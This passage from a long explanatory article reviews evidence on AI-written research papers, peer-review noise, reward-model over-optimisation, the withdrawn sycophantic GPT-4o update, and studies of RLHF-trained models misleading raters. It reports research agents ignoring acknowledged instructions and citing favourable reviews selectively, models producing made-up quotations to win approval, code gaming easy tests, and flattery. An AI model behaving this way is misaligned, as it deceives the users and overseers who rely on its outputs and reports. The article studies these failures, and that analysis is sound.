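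Sakana AI calls this a "Turing Test" of science and says the paper scored higher than 55% of the human-written papers. But *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Even if each of the three AI papers had only a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted about two-thirds of the time.

People also chose what to submit. The team picked three of the roughly 40 ideas the system produced, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each without editing the text or code. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, and left how often it could do so for later.

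They then examined the accepted paper more closely than the reviewers had. It tested a change to the training of neural networks, meant to help them handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the change didn't help. They found from the code that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. One caption misread a graph, and another graph contradicted the paper's claims. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the method changed. A reader could easily think it acted on the network's "hidden state" (its running memory), when it acted on the representation of the inputs. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake when describing the method. A reviewer who gave it a 6 chose a confidence level indicating that they had quite likely not understood central parts of it.

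Yamada and colleagues found errors when they looked at the paper more closely, but they still considered it a borderline acceptance for a workshop and not good enough for the main conference. They had an obvious interest in judging it acceptable for a workshop.

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. The conference received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main proceedings, about one in five (ACL, 2025). But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that people helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers' objections. Good answers can raise a paper's scores, so the acceptance is evidence of those people's abilities as well as Zochi's.

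### How much an acceptance proves

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have twice sent about a tenth of their submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Most papers were rejected by both committees, but of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of all papers, so they did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. They agreed even less on which papers deserved special presentations. One committee picked 29 and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

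The first experiment, in 2014, gave similar results on 166 papers. Its organisers looked for the cause in Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

Once reviewers' leniency is removed, about half of the variation in scores comes from personal opinions that other reviewers of the same paper don't share. The variance was 1.27 for personal opinion and 1.28 for shared quality.

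Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, an accepted AI-written paper is probably not among the worst submissions, but we can infer little else about its quality from its acceptance.

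These experiments predate the AI papers, but reviewing doesn't seem to have become much more or less consistent since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public ICLR scores to simulate second committees for each year from 2017 to 2025, and estimated 20–25% disagreement with no clear trend. This method is less reliable than a real second review, and in one comparison with the 2021 experiment it made committees look more consistent than they were.

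The number of attempts also affects how much an acceptance shows. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. If a developer sent ten different papers of that standard, each to a new committee, the chance of at least one acceptance would be about 80% (1 − 0.851¹⁰). Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI papers are cheap to generate and that developers can announce acceptances without mentioning rejections. Yamada and colleagues did disclose their two rejections, which makes their result easier to interpret than a success reported alone.

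Reviewers also miss errors that anybody with enough patience could find. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that more than 100 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, another leading language conference, cite papers that don't exist, a typical language-model error. An invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, and many of these papers presumably had human authors who used AI for some of the writing. But it shows that nobody looked up those references before the conference accepted the papers.

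### Papers graded by people who had studied the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted stricter graders, so they found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, then asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. Because the findings were unpublished, the agent couldn't have looked them up or learned them in training.

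One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect "distribution shift", where incoming data no longer resemble the earlier data, in models that work with tables of data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of API credit to pay for use of the model, computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

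The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the table-data paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. The very low scores and the reasons for them are more informative than the rejections themselves. NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of submissions in 2021, and at that rate two typical human submissions would both be rejected more than half the time.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments without help. The literature reviews impressed the authors, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The work looked better at the start than at the end, as it did in the experiment in which AI ideas were carried out.

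Most of the problems came from poor judgement. The personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The table-data agent tried six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

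The agents were also warned repeatedly by an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It rejected every draft, over about 15 rounds, and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they treated fatal flaws much like minor ones. Their final reports cited the favourable verdict that the most lenient outside reviewing tool had given to early drafts. Both agents stopped with more than half their API credit unspent. Both ignored instructions they had acknowledged earlier, including the page limit, and exceeding that limit would alone have disqualified the papers.

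Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make a better story. The agents dropped their more exciting claims when those claims failed the tests. Readers could trust most of what the agents reported, but might learn little from it.

The researchers then repeated the table-data project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and agent software, both from OpenAI. This agent found a real dataset in which the shift had occurred naturally, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial shifts. But it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Kirgis and colleagues report that it made no novel contribution either. The repeat makes it less likely that a quirk of one model or its software caused the failures.

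Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and after spending months on their own approach, they may have judged a different one too harshly. The AI reviewer had no competing paper of its own, so its agreement with the graders is some reassurance. But it was never shown a good paper, and it might have rejected that too. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5.

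The most useful addition would be a human comparison, in which other researchers take the same questions and the same six days, and the original authors grade all the papers without knowing which ones the agents wrote. The authors' own papers took months, so a human team might well fail too. Sending the agents' papers to ordinary blind reviewers would also show how much the grader's knowledge matters, since nobody knows whether such reviewers would have accepted them.

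### Searching proposals for copied ideas

The instructions reviewers receive can matter as much as their knowledge. The experts who rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones in 2024 had no particular reason to suspect copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that AI-written research was plagiarised and to look for the source.

The experts examined 50 documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals from the 2024 study's idea-writing program, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four were examples published in that study, and ten were papers by the first version of the AI Scientist. For the new proposals, the experts named a topic they knew well, received five proposals on it and chose three to check.

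They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted a 4 or a 5 as plagiarism, but first asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. By this standard, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) were plagiarised. The share rises to 36% with the six cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the earlier papers' authors included.

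One of the 2024 study's published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. Its steps matched those of a 2023 paper, with new names for the parts. For example, the earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match.

The program that wrote the proposals also checked them for overlap with published work, but this check removed only about 1% of them. To see why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals. A check that searched the literature caught 51% of these when it used Claude and 69% when it used GPT-4o. When given the right source paper, both models detected the copying about 89% of the time. The main difficulty is therefore finding the source, which a specialist may remember. Gupta and Pruthi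 also ran 36 disguised proposals through Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, which caught none of them.

The audit has no human comparison group either. Reviewers in the 2024 study often found the human ideas close to existing work, and experts told to find a source might have found some for those too. Telling people to presume plagiarism also encourages them to see it. In four cases the source authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more, which suggests that the second check was necessary. That check isn't neutral, though, because researchers may like to hear that somebody has copied them. With only 50 documents, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

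"Plagiarism" may also be the wrong word for some cases, because a model could arrive at a known method without reproducing a particular paper. The method isn't novel either way. The audit therefore supports one explanation for why AI ideas' novelty scores fell after researchers carried them out: the first reviewers may have missed similar earlier work.

### The range of AI ideas

Even when each AI idea is original, a large set of them may be repetitive. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared the types of idea that people and models produce. They identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to each of 11,683 papers published at three machine-learning conferences and in *Nature Communications*. They then gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of each paper's earlier works and had them propose a new idea.

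Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted all the ideas by the reason for doing the research and by the kind of method, with seven categories for each. Its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers (kappas of 0.84 and 0.81), although they had used the same sample to develop the categories.

The models proposed ideas that connect separate lines of work much more often than people did. Making such a connection was the main motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and for 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human distribution of motivations, but about 35% of its ideas would need a different type of motivation to match it.

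The task probably explains some of this. The prompt gave the models a handful of papers and asked them to find gaps across them, which encourages ideas that connect the papers. The human researchers had no such instruction. They had also read far more than eight abstracts, and their ideas had held up in experiments and passed peer review. The models might have proposed fewer connections if they had received one earlier paper at a time, or a set of puzzling results. However, Gupta and Pruthi found a narrower range with a different task. The titles of AI proposals on a topic had about three quarters of the spread of human paper titles.

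A narrow range of ideas is a different problem from low quality. In the same study, GPT-5.4-mini also scored the ideas for how precisely they identified an obstacle and how generic they sounded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than the human papers on both (2.60 against 2.56 out of 3 for precision, and 0.37 against 0.48 for generic content, where lower is better). These scores show that a model can favour one type of idea without becoming vague, but they are an AI's ratings of short summaries and don't show that Claude's ideas would work.

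The harm from a narrow range of ideas would appear across a whole field. One researcher who asks a model for an idea may get a good one, but if thousands do so, many could connect the same pairs of topics, while fewer people look for unexplained failures or build new measuring tools.

### Results that a program can check

AI agents have done much better on tasks where software can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples alongside their own failures. In one, agents found ways to train a small language model faster than the human baseline. In another, they improved a technique for training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and outperformed people in a limited comparison. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that writes programs and keeps the best ones, improved on earlier results in mathematics and computing.

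In such tasks, an agent can try many variants and keep the one that scores highest, without judging whether the question is interesting or the evidence is sufficient. Choosing the best of many attempts is also less of a concern than with written proposals, because if the test is sound, the fastest of 200 programs really is fast.

The number of attempts still affects what a result means. Zhang and colleagues describe a test built from 75 data-science competitions, in which OpenAI's o1-preview, since replaced, reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight attempts at each competition, it succeeded at least once in 34.1% of them. If every attempt had an independent 16.9% chance of success, at least one of the eight would have succeeded in about 77% of competitions. The model must therefore have kept failing at many of the same competitions, and extra attempts help much less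 when a task is beyond a system's abilities.

Checking that a program runs also proves less than checking that it solves the task. On 102 scientific programming tasks that Zhang and colleagues discuss, 92.2% of one Claude model's programs ran without crashing, but only 32.4% solved the task, even though the test counted the best of three tries.

Mathematical proofs can be checked especially strictly when they are written in a formal language, because a program such as Lean can then verify that every step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste, patience or opinion of AI. An AI-written proof in ordinary prose is much harder to assess, because a false step can look convincing and a specialist may need days to find it.

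A formal check covers only the statement that the author typed in. If a theorem makes a claim about every number with a certain property, but a slip in the definition means that no number has it, the claim is automatically true and the proof checker will accept the proof. Mathematicians therefore still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and decide whether the theorem is new and worth proving. An agent with the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues describe could pass the check by correctly proving a trivial theorem.

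## Theory of training on an imperfect judge

A poetry reader, a conference reviewer and a proof-checking program each judge only part of what makes a piece of work good. A partial judgement can still help someone choose between two texts, but training a model on it is riskier, because training favours whatever raises the score, including things that don't improve the work. A small worked example shows how much of that training effort is wasted and when it does harm.

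### Choosing the best of 100 outputs

Suppose every text a language model writes has some amount of substance (S) and some amount of surface appeal (A). Both are standard scores, so an average text gets 0 and a text one standard deviation above average gets 1. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. For now they are also independent, which means that a text's appeal tells you nothing about its substance. A judge gives each text the score

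0.3S + 0.95A

These invented weights describe a judge who notices some substance but mostly responds to appeal. The model writes 100 texts, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

When two qualities are independent, the variance of the score is the sum of the squared weights, which here is 0.09 + 0.9025 = 0.9925. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.996.

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected best of n draws from a normal distribution, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For n = 100 this is 2.50, so the winning text's score from this judge is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

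Only part of that lead reflects substance. With normal distributions, the winner's expected S is its lead multiplied by the correlation between S and the score. The correlation is 0.3/0.996, or about 0.30, so the winner's expected S is 0.30 × 2.5, or 0.75. The same calculation gives an expected appeal of about 2.4. The winner is better than average on substance, but its gain is less than a third of the 2.5 expected from a judge who responded only to substance.

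### When appeal costs substance

Substance and appeal may also be negatively correlated. A poem that a newcomer can follow at once has less room for ambiguity, and a proposal that promises a major advance may be less likely to work. Suppose the correlation between S and A is −0.5 and the judge's weights stay the same.

A text with one extra unit of substance now has, on average, half a unit less appeal. The judge adds 0.3 for the substance and takes off 0.475 (half of 0.95) for the lost appeal, so the score drops by 0.175. The scores also vary less than before, because texts high in one quality tend to be low in the other. Their variance is 0.9925 − 0.285 = 0.7075, so their standard deviation is about 0.84. The correlation between substance and the score is therefore −0.175/0.84, or about −0.21. The best-scoring of 100 texts averages about −0.5 on substance and still about 2.4 on appeal.

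This judge gives some weight to substance, and would choose the more substantial of two equally appealing texts. With these weights, selection still lowers substance if the correlation between appeal and substance is below about −0.32, and raises it if the correlation is above that. Selecting harder magnifies the effect in either direction. The judge's top choice among 10,000 texts would average about 1.2 on substance if the two qualities were independent, and −0.8 if their correlation were −0.5.

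Nobody seems to have measured these weights or this correlation for poems or research proposals. The numbers are illustrative and don't measure the size of the effect in any real chatbot.

### Noise and shared bias

The judge in the example is perfectly consistent, but real readers are not. General readers often agree with one another only slightly more than by chance. Suppose each reader uses the same weights but adds a personal error with a standard deviation of 2, unrelated to the text or to other readers' errors. If substance and appeal are independent and a single reader picks the best of 100 texts, the winner averages only 0.34 on substance. If the developer instead averages 100 readers' scores for each text, the variance of the error falls from 4 to 0.04, and the winner averages 0.74 on substance.

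The large panel nearly reaches the consistent judge's 0.75, but no panel of these readers can exceed it, because averaging removes the errors that differ between readers but not the weights they share.

When substance and appeal trade off, a larger panel chooses work with less substance. One noisy reader's choice averages −0.2 on substance, and the choice of 100 readers averages −0.5. The single reader's choice loses less substance because noise weakens the selection for appeal.

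A developer can therefore deal with disagreement among general readers fairly cheaply by buying more ratings. A shared preference for easy text, which the poetry readers seem to have had, is harder to deal with, and more ratings from similar people won't reveal it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training with judges who see only part of what an AI system did and compare its actions according to what they believe happened. It proves that even with unlimited comparisons, standard preference training then favours whatever looks best to the judges, which may differ from what is best. Lang and colleagues had in mind software assistants, such as one that hides an error message from its user. A reader who has the whole poem but misses its subtext is in a slightly different position, but the consequence for training is much the same, since readers can't reward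 something they don't notice.

### Over-optimisation

In practice, a language model is trained with a reward model that predicts the judges' ratings, and some of those predictions are wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of the effects, made with versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since replaced. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

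The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, both when the researchers picked the best of n responses and when they used reinforcement learning. They describe the curve in terms of d, the square root of a standard measure (KL divergence) of how far the model's output has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n selection,

gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxy models and more labels gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the training but over-optimised by about the same amount.

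Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. They show that if the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. Substance behaves this way in the worked example when it is independent of appeal.

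*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example small enough to work through by hand. A model has three possible outputs for a prompt:

| Output | How often the model writes it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The rare bad output gets the highest reward because it has a feature that the reward model wrongly favours. On the model's ordinary outputs, the reward looks reliable because it correlates with true quality at about 0.88. A single output has an average quality of 0.74. Keeping the highest-scoring of four raises the average to 0.84, because a good output usually scores highest. Keeping the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because the bad output appears at least once 87% of the time and is always selected when it does.

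Limited resources can produce the same rise and fall. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a system that improves the qualities in its score by using resources that qualities outside the score also need. Its main example is a video site that optimises advertising revenue and engagement at the expense of diversity and the community's well-being.

A simpler version with two qualities shows the mechanism. Suppose a text is worth S + A, where S is its substance and A is its appeal, and the writer's effort limits S² + A² to 100. (S and A are plain amounts here, not standard scores.) A text with S at 9 and A at 4.4 is worth 13.4. Raising appeal to 7.1 lowers substance to 7.1, and the text is worth 14.1. Raising appeal to 10 leaves no substance, and the text is worth 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed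 score that omits a quality will eventually leave people worse off than when they started. They also find that updating the score as the situation changes can avoid this.

Later work disagrees about how general the curve is. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as other possibilities. The worked example supports the second view, since substance rises steadily when it is independent of appeal and falls from the start when their correlation is −0.5. The size of a score's errors matters less than whether they favour particular outputs, since adding the same amount to every output's score does not change their ranking.

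Several recent training runs have gone wrong in this way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, so the language model kept apologising until training collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model for legal questions. Of 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and it improved on only four. Its answers also gained citations and legal jargon, and became 86 words longer on average.

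More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40%. The same pattern held, though less tightly, when random errors changed 33.6% of the labels, so training can tolerate a lot of noise.

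That experiment doesn't show that training can tolerate bias, because the gold model supplied every label and also served as the standard of quality. If it had scored easy text higher, the proxies would have learned to do the same, and the results would have looked just as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own study, which leaves out any gap between what judges choose and what people really want. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test their law on human preferences.

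Collecting fresh labels during training has the same problem. It slows over-optimisation because judges see the strange new outputs and mark them down. In Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the training into k rounds with new labels adds βd ln k to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from 10 to 20. But new labels from the same kind of judge can correct only the flaws those judges notice.

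### Whose judgement should count

So far S has stood for what really matters, but a general reader might reject that assumption. If people enjoy the easy poem more, perhaps it is the better poem and the critics are the biased ones.

The philosopher David Hume made the classic case for trained judges in *Of the Standard of Taste*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* dates to 1757. He argues that some qualities in a work are naturally fitted to please, and that people differ in how well they perceive them. He uses this to explain why nobody takes seriously the view that feelings can't be mistaken when the case is extreme, such as a claim that the minor poet John Ogilby was as good as Milton. The reasoning behind that view is that a feeling, unlike an opinion about a fact, refers to nothing beyond itself.

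Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the cask is emptied, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that the men would have been just as good at tasting if nobody had emptied the cask, but that it would have been much harder to convince anyone.

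Critics of writing seldom have independent evidence that their judgments are right, so Hume relies on the joint verdict of people with good sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparable works and freedom from prejudice. He thinks a "flutter or hurry of thought" on first reading obscures a work's character, and that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. If he is right, readers who rate poems after about a minute each will favour some that they would later tire of.

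The weak point in Hume's account is identifying the right critics. If critics agree only because their training gave them the same tastes, their joint verdict also has a shared bias, and adding more such critics would not remove it. Hume says that whether someone is a good judge is a question of fact, which people must argue about like any other disputed fact. He also relies on the test of time, which can't yet be applied to a newly generated story.

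Marco and colleagues think readers' tastes legitimately differ, so they object to averaging ratings as if those differences were noise. Hume partly agrees. He says a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age, and that a critic who condemns every style but one is mistaken. Legitimate differences in taste are a reason to fit separate reward models to different kinds of reader instead of pooling everyone's choices.

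Not every difference is legitimate in this way, though. Hume observes that many people with a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out, which suggests that some readers rate difficult poems low because they miss something in them.

A different argument is that a text should be judged by how well it suits its intended readers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem wants the person with the birthday to enjoy it, so a poem that impresses critics but bores that person has failed. Hume also lends this argument some support, since he says that every work has a purpose and that a critic must adopt the point of view of its intended audience.

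For everyday writing, this argument seems the strongest of the three, but paid annotators are not the audience, and they may read much faster than people reading for pleasure. Readers can also change their minds. A developer who wants to serve them should care whether they still like a text a week later, and a quick choice between two responses does not record that. Trained judges have a better claim to decide whether a story is a literary achievement, especially when they can show other readers what they found.

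### Where an idea either works or fails

The dispute is much weaker when somebody can test the work. For example, whether a new prompting method makes a model more accurate is a question of fact. If two people disagree about it, they can run the method, and the result won't depend on their tastes.

The AI ideas in the Stanford experiment worked less well than experts had forecast, so we can say the forecasts were too high without deciding whose taste is better.

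Hume thought that science was in practice less settled than taste, because philosophical systems come and go while people continue to admire Virgil. But his examples of science are abstract philosophy and theology, where three months of experiments would not have settled a dispute. They are closer to the parts of research that a test leaves open, such as whether a question is important, which measure of success to use and whether a method is really new. Conversely, anyone can check some parts of writing, such as whether a plot contradicts itself or a cited paper exists.

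### Predictions for three kinds of judgement

The worked example extends to other judges, again with invented numbers. Suppose experts score a text as 0.8S + 0.6A. Suppose also that an outcome test measures only S, with a random error as large as the natural variation in S, and is so expensive that the developer can test only five candidates.

| Judgement used for selection | Substance, if independent of appeal | Substance, if the correlation is −0.5 |
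|---|---|---|
| General readers, best of 100 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Experts, best of 100 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Outcome test, best of 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Training on general readers' choices should make text more appealing to them whether or not there is a trade-off. If the trade-off is weak, experts should also like the trained model's writing better, though they will notice less improvement than general readers do. If it is strong, the two groups' opinions should diverge as training continues, and adding annotators or comparisons should not reverse this.

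Training on experts' judgments should do better on substance as long as the experts can perceive it. They plausibly can in a finished story, but this is doubtful for untested research proposals. In the Stanford experiment, experts' forecasts had almost no correlation with how well the projects turned out, although there were only 43 projects. A model trained on such forecasts should get better at writing exciting proposals, with little or no improvement in how often the ideas work. A model could also learn to exploit experts' tastes, such as a liking for ambiguous endings.

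Selecting on outcome tests should keep improving whatever they measure, even when that trades off against appeal. Their main drawback in the example is the amount of work they require. Using the same noisy test to select from 100 candidates instead of five would raise substance to about 1.8, but all 100 research ideas would have to be carried out. A test can also omit things that matter. If substance and appeal trade off, selecting on results alone lowers appeal, so a model trained only on whether its methods work may write papers that are harder to read.

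## Training experiments and records from deployed models

If general readers prefer an AI poem, a model trained on their choices might write more poems like it. This is only a prediction, because the poetry and short-story researchers didn't train a model on the ratings they collected. Better evidence comes from models that developers have trained on people's approval, experts' edits or test results, and one of the best-known cases is a product update that failed.

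### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of earlier chats. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

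A small change in the weights given to different reward signals can be enough to make a model's answers more agreeable. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.3 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 1 point higher on users' votes (invented numbers). If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the votes 0.2, the agreeable answer scores 0.04 points lower overall. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it scores 0.09 points higher, and training then makes agreeable answers more common.

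Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The testers noticed something that the users' votes didn't show, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. Users also helped to expose the fault, since OpenAI reversed the update after two days of monitoring that included their feedback. People may enjoy one agreeable answer but tire of many. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". It adds that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a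 single default couldn't suit them all.

OpenAI changed several things at once and gives no figures for the votes or the user trial, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs votes. The model did well with users in the trial but was still bad enough that OpenAI withdrew it within a week. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such problems even when user trials look good.

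### Approval from raters in a hurry

A thumbs vote can't be checked against a right answer, so Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used tasks that have one. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, both since replaced, on rewards designed to imitate human approval. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether outputs were correct, without telling them which outputs came from before the training and which from after.

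| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, rewarded by a model of people's ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, rewarded by a model of chatbot users' votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. The trained story model produced more convincing made-up quotations and statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the tests the students wrote for it.

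The readers had three minutes per question, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), or about 15 minutes of reading, so most readers can't have read them in full. On the first task, the readers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. The students had ten minutes and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

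Part of this well-known result has failed to replicate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, re-ran the version that used chatbot users' votes. They found that the original code cut each story to under 500 tokens, so in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it couldn't check the answers. Together, these problems meant that training could only make the arguments sound more convincing. In their runs with the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

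Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave it and the reward model the full stories, and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They cut the stories for both the model and the reward model, so the test can't show for which of the two the full text mattered more.

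Wen's team replied that they had deliberately given the reward model only part of each story, because human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

Chandna and colleagues' criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models more misleading, but it doesn't overturn the finding that people approved more of this model's wrong answers. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, and a model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more persuasively in the other 28%. They also didn't retrain the other two versions, though they note that the programming code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened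 in products trained on users' feedback.

### Overused words

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "underscore", far more often than people do. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) looked for the cause by comparing versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 from before and after preference training. Both versions completed 9,853 half-finished abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words after the training, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. Of the 814 words that became significantly more common, 813 were also more common in the later version's text than in the real abstracts.

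The later version had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training, so preference training isn't the only possible cause. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people like these words. They generated thousands of abstracts from the same notes, then paired versions of similar length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited raters in African and Asian countries where AI companies often hire people for this work. The raters chose the version with more of the overused words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

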